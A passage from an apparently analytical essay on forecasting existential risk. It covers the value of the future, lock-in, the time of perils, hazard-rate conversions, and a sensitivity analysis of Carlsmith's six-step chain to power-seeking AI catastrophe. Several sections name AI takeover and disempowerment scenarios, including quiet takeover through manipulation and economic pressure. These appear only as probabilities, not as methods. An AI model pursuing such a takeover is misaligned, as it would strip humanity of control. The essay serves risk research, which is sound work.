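The relevant comparison is with things that future people are likely to make, not with all possible arrangements of matter. Almost all possible arrangements are worthless, but almost none are working cars either, and General Motors still makes cars. The evidence on the relevant comparison is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than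 the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this defence, but deny that it would establish Dichotomy even if it were correct.

Their main reason is that different groups may divide up the universe. A group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against much stronger attackers because distances are so great. If a group that makes the best use of its resources gets 30% of the star systems, and the others create almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3. Raising that group's share to 31% would add 0.01 without preventing any catastrophe. With thousands of independent groups, however, good and bad societies might average out, so most futures with any survivors would be worth about the same. Trajectory impacts would then be hard to achieve, even though the future would be far from the best feasible one.

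Moral uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we give 50% credence to a theory on which the future is worth either 0 or 1, and 50% to one on which it could be worth anything in between. Half of the probability then lies between the extremes. This would matter less if far more value were at stake under the first theory, but there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories. Some methods would let the theory with the most extreme claims determine every decision, however unlikely it was.

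### A weaker dichotomy

Owen Cotton-Barratt (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Effective Altruism Forum) thinks this version of Dichotomy was implausible from the start and doubts that Bostrom ever held it. He finds a weaker version more appealing. He suggests that many things could become locked in and predictably move the long-term future away from the best outcomes, but that *most* of them would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those would be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already require preventing them.

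This would save Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is all Cotton-Barratt thinks it was meant to be. A rule of thumb can have exceptions, and he accepts that an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and an indifferent one would be an exception. To replace Maxipok, critics would have to show that people would do more good by following some other rule. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer useful suggestions but don't show this.

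His proposal depends on exactly how bad lock-ins are. In the opening table, lock-in is worth 0.1 and the open future 0.5, so lock-in keeps 20% of the open future's value and would be one of his exceptions. If lock-in were worth 0.04, it would keep 8% and fit his rule. Nobody can estimate the value of a future dictatorship precisely enough to distinguish 0.04 from 0.1, so it is hard to say how common the exceptions are.

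### Futures worse than extinction

All four scenarios in the opening table had positive values, but a permanent regime that tortured enormous numbers of people would have a negative value. A value of −1 means that a coin toss between this regime and the best feasible future would be as good as extinction. At −3, a 25% chance of the regime would cancel out a 75% chance of the best feasible future.

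The next table changes only the average value of lock-in, which has a probability of 15%. The fourth column gives the gain in long-run value from deflecting a hypothetical asteroid that has a 1% chance of killing everyone before any of the four scenarios begins. This shows how the value of lock-in affects the case for preventing extinction.

| Value of lock-in | Acute risk without the asteroid | Long-run value without the asteroid | Gain from deflecting the asteroid | Gain from moving one point of probability from lock-in to the open future |
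|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.0038 | 0.004 |
| −1 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.0022 | 0.015 |
| −3 | 10% | −0.09 | −0.0009 | 0.035 |

Long-run value becomes negative once lock-in is worth less than about −2.4 on average. The average could fall that low even if only a small share of dictatorships were hellish. If 99% of lock-ins were worth 0.1 and the other 1% were worth about −310, the average would be −3. The sign of the total would then depend on an outcome with a probability of 0.15%, which a forecaster could easily leave out.

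In the bottom row, deflecting the asteroid lowers long-run value, because it restores a future that is worse than nothing on average. We might still want to deflect it for the sake of the eight billion people alive today, who count for almost nothing in long-run value. But we could no longer cite all the future people who would get to live as a reason to prevent extinction.

Other work to improve the future keeps its value. Preventing lock-in becomes more valuable as lock-in gets worse, and moving one percentage point of probability from AI takeover to the open future still adds 0.0045 in every row. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue, about AI safety, that if a long-lasting civilisation will exist whether or not AI takes over, it is worth making that civilisation better even if it would have been better for none to exist.

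The right priority depends on the whole distribution of future value. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* distinguishes three cases. If there is a significant chance of a terrible future, we should concentrate on making such futures less likely or less bad. If terrible futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously in value, we should try to turn good futures into superb ones. If extinction and a moderately good future are both likely, and anything more extreme is nearly impossible, we should concentrate on preventing extinction. The essay reports no strong arguments for any particular distribution and suggests that people probably rely mostly on intuition.

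### Is the future better than nothing?

Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, considers the possibility that we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. Expert political forecasts become little better than chance after about five years, while some arguments for preventing extinction assume that people will have good lives for the next billion years. If we are that ignorant, we should consider every utopia as likely as an equally extreme dystopia. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, and the main benefit of preventing extinction is saving the people alive today.

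Kruus tests how much this matters using an earlier analysis of the cost of reducing extinction risk from pandemics. That analysis assumed that 10¹⁶ future years of life were at stake and gave six estimates of the cost of saving each year. Five were below $100, which is roughly what the best global health charities spend to save a year of life. If only people alive today count, 4 × 10¹¹ life-years are at stake, and Kruus finds that only one of the six estimates stays below $100.

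This calculation contains a mistake. With 25,000 times fewer life-years, each should cost 25,000 times as much, but Kruus's costs rise only about 250-fold. The new figures fit a calculation that multiplied by the 99% of the risk that would remain instead of the 1% that the spending would remove. Correcting this raises the lowest cost to about $3,100 per life-year, which makes the argument from ignorance even stronger than Kruus thought.

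Correcting the mistake also weakens Kruus's reassuring finding that a 50.1% chance of a positive future would be enough to bring four of the six costs back below about $100. In that model, futures range evenly from ones where every life is good to ones where every life is bad. If p is the probability that the future is positive, the expected number of good life-years minus bad ones is (p − 0.5) × 10¹⁶. The fourth-lowest of the original costs, $31, therefore stays below $100 only if p is at least 81%. A probability barely above 50% is enough only if the future is much larger. With 10²⁴ future people, a probability of 50.00000001% would make the future worth as much as 10¹⁴ good lives.

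We are probably not completely ignorant, though. Being unable to predict an election in ten years doesn't mean that our descendants are as likely to aim for misery as for happiness. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson thinks future people are more likely to want their descendants to be happy than miserable, and will have better technology to achieve this. Optimists can also point to rising life expectancy, falling child mortality and growing concern for people outside one's own group.

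Much of the opposing case concerns beings who can't choose how they live. Many writers on animal welfare believe that most farmed animals have lives worse than not existing, and that wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. If animals or digital minds greatly outnumber humans in the future, the total value might not be positive even if humans are happy. Kruus adds that natural selection can favour unpleasant feelings, such as fear, that help animals survive.

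An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in seconds, but nothing can improve them that much so quickly, so natural selection favored terrible pain more strongly than overwhelming joy. MacAskill and Assadi infer that beings with a different origin might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. That could be a reason for hope, though it is unclear whether anyone would choose to create such beings.

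These arguments give some reason to expect a positive future for humans, but much less reason to expect one for nonhumans. The forecaster who gives lock-in a value of 0.1 has already taken a position on this, and should at least check how bad the worst lock-ins would have to be to make the total negative.

### When the expected value does not exist

So far, the difficulty has been telling whether the expected value is positive or negative. Wilkinson argues that the expected value may not exist, even if every possible future has a finite value.

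The *Pasadena game* shows how an expected value can be undefined. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 if that takes one toss, lose 2 if it takes two, win 8/3 if it takes three and lose 4 if it takes four, and the prizes and penalties keep growing. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms approach 0.69. But if we take two negative terms after each positive one, the same terms approach 0.35, and other orders can give any total. The outcomes of a gamble have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

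The *Cauchy distribution* has the same problem. Its graph resembles a bell curve centred on zero, but extreme outcomes are much more likely. In its standard form, outcomes between 10 and 100 add about 0.73 to the expected value, as do those between 100 and 1,000, between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on forever. The negative outcomes subtract the same amounts. The average is 0 if we ignore everything beyond −1,000 and +1,000, but about 0.73 if we extend only the upper limit to 10,000, and neither cut-off is more correct.

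Wilkinson thinks the value of the future could follow a similar distribution. In one scenario, civilisation spreads to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually prevents them from affecting one another. Each settlement might die out, but is at least as likely to found another. The more settlements there are, the less likely they are all to perish, so there is a small but significant chance of an enormous amount of life. The average life might be good or bad. The good possibilities add up to positive infinity and the bad ones to negative infinity, so the total is undefined. It remains undefined even if good lives are more likely than bad ones, because both sums are still infinite.

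We could avoid the problem only if we were *certain* that physics rules out such growth, or that some disaster could strike every settlement at once. Mixing even a one-in-a-billion chance of an undefined gamble with an ordinary one makes the whole gamble undefined. We could then never use expected value theory to show that one action was better than another. We could not even use it to show that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future were equally good choices, or that saving a child was better than doing nothing.

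One way to avoid this absurd result is to give less weight to extreme outcomes, so that each additional good life counts for less than the one before and the sums become finite. When the stakes are positive, this is a form of risk aversion, and Wilkinson asked whether people who reject it have an alternative.

He considers several ways of extending expected value theory. *Relative expectation theory* compares two actions by matching the worst outcome of one with the worst of the other, the median with the median, the best with the best and so on, then averaging the differences. This correctly favours saving the child if nothing else changes, but it can't compare actions that change the probability of extinction, which matter most to a forecaster of catastrophes.

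He prefers a theory that ignores equally improbable extremes at both ends, say the best 1% and the worst 1%, and averages the rest. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller fractions and uses the number that the averages approach. A symmetrical gamble centred on zero gets a value of zero, as we would expect. He can also compare changes to the probability of extinction by applying the same method to the differences between actions. However, the theory violates *independence*, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same third gamble.

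It also implies that if good futures are more likely than bad ones in his model, any increase in humanity's chance of long-term survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. If bad futures are more likely, any such increase is worse than doing nothing. Whether good or bad futures are more likely would then matter more than any other input, and it is one of the inputs we know least about.

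Wilkinson concludes that, at least in this model, people can count all lives equally, add up their value, remain neutral about risk and still compare their options. He allows that his theory, too, might fail in a more complicated model, which would revive the argument for risk aversion.

The opening table avoids these problems by assuming that each scenario has an average value. If there is any chance that the open future contains Wilkinson's spreading settlements, ordinary expected value theory can't justify giving it a value of 0.5, or any other number. The open future's acute risk would still be 10%, because probabilities can't exceed 1, however much is at stake.

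## Risk in later centuries and the choice of time horizon

The opening table stops in 2100 and gives each future a single value. To choose that value, a forecaster has to assume something about how long civilisation will last afterwards, and therefore about the risk in every later century. Even for the near future, published estimates often cover different periods, so we have to convert them before comparing them.

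### Converting between periods

An estimate for "by 2070" made in 2021 covers 49 years, one for "by 2100" made in 2022 covers 78 years, and Ord's estimates cover 100 years. Without further assumptions, we know only that an event is at least as likely to happen by a later date as by an earlier one.

The simplest further assumption is that the risk is constant. If the chance of catastrophe in each period is p, given that none has happened yet, the probability over n periods is

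P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To convert a total risk P over n years into a constant annual risk p, we use p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 over a century becomes about 0.18% a year, or 8.7% over 50 years.

Small monthly risks add up quickly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule limiting each AI company to less than 1% existential risk per month. A company at that limit would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a 45% chance within five years. With three such companies, the risk over one year would be 30% if their risks were independent.

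In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) makes this calculation with *hazard rates*. A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to H = 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%.

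The next table converts four estimates from earlier sections, assuming a constant risk:

| Estimate | As published | Risk per year | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021), power-seeking AI | 5.1% in 49 years | 0.11% | 10% |
| Ord, unaligned AI | 10% in 100 years | 0.11% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, extinction from any cause | 1% in 78 years | 0.013% | 1.3% |
| Christiano, irreversible damage | 46% in the 10 years after powerful AI | 6% | 99.8% |

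Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 is half of Ord's estimate for the whole century, but the two are equivalent if the risk is constant over time. Constant risk is a doubtful assumption because the AI systems that Carlsmith worried about did not yet exist. If they arrive early and people learn to control them by 2070, the risk over the whole century could stay close to 5%, but if they arrive in 2065, most of the danger could come after 2070.

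The assumption gives an absurd result in the last row, because Christiano was estimating the risk from one great change and did not suggest that humanity would face a 6% risk every year afterwards.

Gan uses a distinction from Bostrom that helps show when a constant rate makes sense. *State hazard* comes from being in a dangerous situation, such as having a powerful AI system in use, and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger system. If developers take twice as long to make the same advances and gain nothing from extra safety research, the total state hazard doubles but the total step hazard stays the same. A constant rate can be reasonable for a state hazard, but a step hazard should be assigned to the time of the step.

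Even a state hazard can change quickly. Gan's model starts from an example in which 18 months of rapid AI progress carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. If that risk were spread evenly, the hazard would be 0.077 a month, but in the model it grows with the systems' capability. Gan sets a ceiling close to 0.01 a month, and without any protection from safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling.

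### The value of surviving this century

Ord devised a simple model of how later risk affects the value of survival, and Thorstad develops it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction in each century is r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

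V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ...

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. If we subtract this from the original, only the first term remains:

V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r), so V = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 1/6, the future is worth 5v.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we do survive it, we gain v for this century and V for the later ones, and v + V = v/r. The benefit is therefore

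f × r × v/r = fv.

If every century has the same risk and the same value, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century of value, whether that risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but also that humanity probably won't last as long afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

The result changes if later centuries are safer. Let q be the risk in every century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, and the benefit of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

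f × r × v/q.

If q is 0.1%, surviving this century is worth 1,000v, and removing a risk of 1/6 is worth about 167v. The S × F formula could leave out later survival because it was the same for every action being compared. But to compare preventing extinction with helping people alive today, we need to estimate how long the future will last.

### Thorstad's argument

Many people who think that reducing existential risk has astronomical value also think that the risk this century is very high, at around 20%. Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first. In the simple model, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth no more than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

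Pessimism further weakens the case for reducing risk if we compare equal reductions in percentage points. Reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk in every century is 20%, but 0.5v if it is 0.2%.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates this effect in dollars by reworking the pandemic analysis that Kruus also used. One method in that analysis gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad added the risk of extinction from other causes and assumed that the spending would reduce pandemic risk only this century. The cost then rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 if the total risk is 1% per century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if it is 20%. The spending prevents the same number of pandemics at either level of risk, but the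 expected future is one-twentieth as long at 20%.

He also criticises a calculation by Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That would be 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. But Bostrom's calculation treats survival for the whole billion years as a single event, and a tiny reduction in the risk over that period can require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

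Thorstad considers whether a future that keeps getting better would rescue the case for astronomical value. Suppose the nth century is worth n times as much as the first, or n² times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to n | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
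| In proportion to n² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |

Growth raises the estimated value of the future far more for people who are optimistic about risk than for pessimists, because humanity has much chance of reaching the most valuable centuries only if risk is low.

If we permanently cut the risk in every century by a fraction f, the benefit is (v/r) × f/(1 − f). If the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth only 5/9 of a century, and even a 90% cut is worth just 45 centuries. Few projects could plausibly achieve either cut.

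### The time of perils

A pessimist can avoid Thorstad's conclusion by arguing that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the "time of perils". If it lasts N centuries, including this one, the benefit of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

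The first term is the value we gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed v. The second is the value we gain afterwards. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because surviving this century adds little if we are likely to die out in the next few.

The table shows the benefit of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century:

| Risk per century afterwards | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
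|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

The benefit is astronomical only if the risk falls soon and by a very large amount. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and has good reason to take precautions. The second is almost certain to die within the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

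Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its new powers. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population already has an interest in protecting 5% of the people at risk. If every country acted as one, they would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as that country has alone.

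A civilisation on many planets could survive an asteroid or a supervolcano that destroyed one of them, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI capable of taking over the Earth could very probably reach Mars too, and someone could very probably carry an engineered disease there. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but building them would take many millennia, so they could not bring the time of perils to an early end.

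*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk could therefore follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling, as some kinds of pollution do when countries grow richer.

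In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total hazard, summed over all future time, is finite. If the hazard is 0.2 this century and halves every century, the total is 0.4, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If the hazard falls more slowly, to 0.2/2 in the second century, 0.2/3 in the third and so on, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

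Thorstad calls the wealth argument one of the best for the time of perils, but he criticised an earlier version by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of risk. He also pointed out that safety technology can be dangerous, as when people who can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers Thorstad's criticism, because new technology in the model raises the hazard directly unless people give up some consumption to reduce it.

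The model doesn't answer the worry that governments may choose badly. Its planner makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, though it may give distant generations little weight. Real countries are tempted to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from declining, and in its simulations the hazard rises with consumption.

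The same model shows how the choice of time horizon can reverse our view of a policy. Suppose risk depends only on the level of technology and will eventually fall far enough for humanity to survive. Faster progress may make a catastrophe more likely in the next few decades, but it reduces the total risk because humanity spends less time at the dangerous levels. A forecaster who counts only catastrophes before 2050 would oppose a policy that speeds up progress, while one who counts all catastrophes would support it. If the danger comes from each new advance instead, the effect of faster progress is less clear. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

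Many people now expect AI to end the time of perils as well as to cause most of its danger. They hope that AI systems with the right goals would stop dangerous AI systems, prevent pandemics and wars, and help humanity spread through space. Thorstad set this argument aside in his article because it raised too many separate questions. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises the argument might need.

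Five of the conditions concern whether AI could reduce the risk and keep it low. The AI systems would have to be able to deal with other existential risks, defeat or prevent misaligned AI, and keep the right goals indefinitely. People with bad intentions must never control these systems, and no unforeseen danger must destroy humanity before AI reduces the risk. Bernard doubts that even very advanced AI could prevent every supervolcano or war between great powers. Preventing engineered pandemics might require more surveillance than people would accept.

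If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.56% chance of being right. Bernard offers this only as an illustration and warns that it is open to the multiple-stage fallacy. The premises are unlikely to be independent, since an AI system that could contain its rivals would probably also be good at stopping pandemics. Several premises, such as the one about whether animals will have good lives, affect the value of the future but not its length. If we keep just the five premises about risk and give each a 75% chance, conditional on the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true is 24%, or 3% if each has a 50% chance.

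### Is a small chance enough?

Even a low probability of extremely high stakes could make survival extremely valuable. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad 2025), argues that a 1% chance of such stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

The benefit of removing all of this century's risk depends on how far risk might fall afterwards. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 1/6 per century forever and a 1% chance that it falls after this century. If the lower risk is 0.1% per century, the benefit is 0.99 × v + 0.01 × 167v, or about 2.7v. If it is one in a million, the same 1% chance raises the benefit to about 1,670v.

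Thorstad replies that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis have to justify the 1%. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time, and nobody thinks we should give it a 1% chance without evidence. The most ambitious versions of the hypothesis also require risk to be 10–20% this century, fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and stay low for perhaps a million years or longer.

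In the comments on that post, Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1% was only an illustration. He had objected that Thorstad's earlier work treated the lack of a conclusive argument for the time of perils hypothesis as enough to dismiss it. Thorstad (2022) had called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Yetter-Chappell also considers the time of perils far more credible than a future ruled by Carol.

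A large fall in risk can matter even if it is unlikely. A 1-in-10,000 chance that risk falls to one in a million per century adds about 17v to the benefit of removing this century's risk. But Thorstad is right that we can't choose a probability just because it is large enough to matter. His objections to the arguments from wisdom, space and wealth are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall so far, but they do not show that the chance is as low as 1 in 10,000.

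### Changing risk and growing value

Rethink Priorities also built models that combine four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth, giving 20 scenarios. Risk could stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, return for a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. The value of each year could stay the same, grow in proportion to time or to its square or cube, or grow quickly and then level off. The models work in years rather than centuries, so they can represent a project whose effects last for only part of a century.

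In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for the next 100 years, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Every year has the same value. A project that halves the risk for the next five years is worth about half a year of life at today's level if we count only the next 100 years. It is worth about 28.6 years if the universe ends after 10,000 years, and about 45 years if we set no end date. The project reduces near-term risk by the same amount in all three calculations, but its value varies about ninetyfold depending on the time horizon.

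The results depended most on how value grew over time. With a single dangerous period, a given reduction in risk was worth about 11 million times as much if value grew with the cube of time as if it stayed constant. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation spreading through space, because the volume it can reach grows with the cube of the distance it has travelled.

The other inputs mattered much less. With constant value, nearly all the results stayed within a factor of ten of the median when both the pattern of risk and the duration of the project's effects varied. In one set of results, longer-lasting effects made a project up to 30 times as valuable. Adding a second dangerous period reduced the value by only about a quarter. Across all 20 scenarios, with the duration of the effects held fixed, the highest result was about eight orders of magnitude above the lowest.

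However, these comparisons usually kept the risk after the dangerous period at 0.01% a year. If that risk were ten times lower, the future would be about ten times as valuable with constant value, but about 10,000 times as valuable with cubic growth. Later risk could therefore matter as much as growth if the models varied it widely enough.

Even a risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity only about a 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of surviving another million years, so a forecaster who chooses it has almost ruled out a very long future. Someone who is unsure of the later risk should work out the value of the future under each possible risk and average those values rather than the risks, as in Ord's example of the institution with an uncertain lifetime.

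The expected number of centuries humanity survives can be infinite if we are uncertain enough about the risk per century. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, but we think every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), so the expected number of centuries survived is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which is infinite even though the chance of extinction in the first century is 50%.

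## How far the total moves when inputs or structure change

Carlsmith's low and high credences for his six steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate of 5% moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he instead drew each step's value at random from a range, the totals varied somewhat less, but he warned that this method misses some of the correlations between steps.

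*Sensitivity analysis* measures how far the total moves when its inputs or structure change. We can change one input at a time, set all the inputs low or high together, sample them from distributions, or change how the calculation connects them. These four tests can give very different impressions of the same estimate.

### Four tests of one chain

Suppose the odds of each of Carlsmith's steps could be half or twice his estimate. The odds of feasibility, for example, are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Halving them gives a probability of 48%, and doubling them gives 79%. The last two columns show the total when we change one step this way and leave the others at his estimates.

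| Step | Carlsmith's credence | Half the odds | Twice the odds | Total with this step low | Total with this step high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 48% | 79% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Incentives | 80% | 67% | 89% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Alignment | 40% | 25% | 57% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Damage | 65% | 48% | 79% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 25% | 57% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 97% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
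| **All six together** | | | | **0.9%** | **17.6%** |

If we change one step at a time, the total stays between 3.2% and 7.3%. Because the total is the product of six credences, cutting any of them by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth. A step matters more if its credence could plausibly change by a large proportion, and a credence of 95% has almost no room to rise. In a sum, the same proportional change has a bigger effect when the risk is larger. Tripling Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war adds only 0.2 percentage points to the sum of his risks, while tripling his 10% for AI adds 20.

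Changing all six steps together gives a much wider range, from 0.9% to 17.6%. The low end is close to Carlsmith's 1%, but to reach his 40% we would have to multiply the odds of every step by about four. Changing all the steps together is a reasonable test if one mistake could affect every step. If the errors are unrelated, it exaggerates the uncertainty, because all six are unlikely to go in the same direction.

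If each of the six steps is independently equally likely to have its low or its high value, there are 64 equally likely combinations. Only one has all six steps low, and 58 give a total between about 1.3% and 12%. The mean is 5.0%, but it rises to 9.2% if the steps are perfectly correlated, so that all six are low or all six are high.

The fourth test changes which events can lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith's damage step requires AI systems to do more than $1 trillion of damage, but a system might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a quiet takeover if the first three steps happen and the damage does not. This adds 0.208 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.95, or 1.4 percentage points. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a takeover if incentives are strong but alignment is manageable, perhaps because one reckless developer skips the precautions. This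 adds 0.52 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.95, or 3.0 points. Together, these additions raise the total to 9.5% with all six of Carlsmith's credences unchanged. Doubling the odds of any single step would have raised the original total to 7.3% at most.

### Which step divides the reviewers

Ten people, including Carlsmith, gave a number for all six steps, so we can compare their estimates to see where they disagree. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is a better guide than the difference between them, because a given proportional change has the same effect on the total at every step.

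| Step | Range, all ten | Ratio | Range without Thorstad | Ratio without Thorstad | Share of the variation in totals without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.1–80% | 800 | 15–80% | 5.3 | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5–95% | 190 | 20–95% | 4.8 | 25% |
| Damage | 10–90% | 9 | 10–90% | 9 | 17% |
| Incentives | 20–90% | 4.5 | 50–90% | 1.8 | 2% |
| Feasibility | 25–90% | 3.6 | 25–90% | 3.6 | 20% |
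| Catastrophe | 50–98% | 2.0 | 50–98% | 2.0 | 11% |

Alignment is by far the most divisive step when Thorstad's estimates are included, followed by disempowerment. Excluding his estimates makes damage the most divisive step and moves incentives from fourth place to last.

The second ranking also depends on one person, the first anonymous reviewer, who gave damage 10%. The next lowest figure, excluding Thorstad's, was 40%. Without Thorstad and this reviewer, the ratio for damage would be only 2.3. Wallace isn't in the table because he gave no number for the last step, but including his 10% for feasibility would raise the feasibility ratio from 3.6 to 9.

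The last column uses everyone's answers instead of only the two extremes. The logarithm of the total is the sum of the logarithms of the six steps, so we can divide its variance exactly among them. Each step's share is the covariance between its logarithm and the logarithm of the total, divided by that variance. By this measure, damage falls to fourth place. The reviewer who gave it 10% also gave at least 80% to feasibility, alignment and disempowerment, so their total was not unusually low. No single step dominates, though alignment and disempowerment together account for half the variation.

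These nine people's answers also show how far the second test can exaggerate. Multiplying the lowest answers to each step gives 0.02%, and multiplying the highest gives 54%, almost 3,000 times as much. But the nine people's own totals range only from 0.4% to 44%, a ratio of about 108, because nobody was the most optimistic or the most pessimistic at every step.

### An interactive version

Martin, Chrisman and Englander rebuilt Carlsmith's chain as an interactive model for the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. Users set a slider for each of the six steps, and the model shows the probability of reaching each one. They can use any reviewer's answers instead of their own, or weight some reviewers more than others. They can also move one slider at a time to rank the steps by their effect on the total.

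To reflect the reviewers' disagreement, the model can fit a bell curve to the logarithms of their odds for each of the six steps. It then repeatedly draws a value from each curve, converts the values to probabilities, and multiplies them. In one version, about 10% of the resulting totals were above 17%, and about 5% were above 27%.

When Martin, Chrisman and Englander started from Carlsmith's credences and widened the distributions around them, the median total risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. Wider distributions raise the median risk if the model instead lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, because they then lower the median chance of survival. A forecaster who reports medians should therefore check whether the result depends on modelling the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival.

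The model also includes estimates based on broad comparisons, such as how often past predictions of extinction or of transformative technology were right. Users choose how much weight to give these estimates. Suppose the six steps give 5% and the comparisons give 1%. The weighted average is 4% if the steps get three times as much weight as the comparisons, and 3% if the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

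The workshop participants also questioned the steps themselves. They found the requirement of $1 trillion in damage awkward for a covert takeover. Several wanted to split the alignment step in two, asking separately whether anyone builds a misaligned system and how hard it is to build an aligned one. The current step covers both worlds where careful developers have aligned systems that could help with defence and worlds where nobody does, so anyone estimating the damage step has to average over the two.

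### An attempt to find the source of a disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, whom the institute found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

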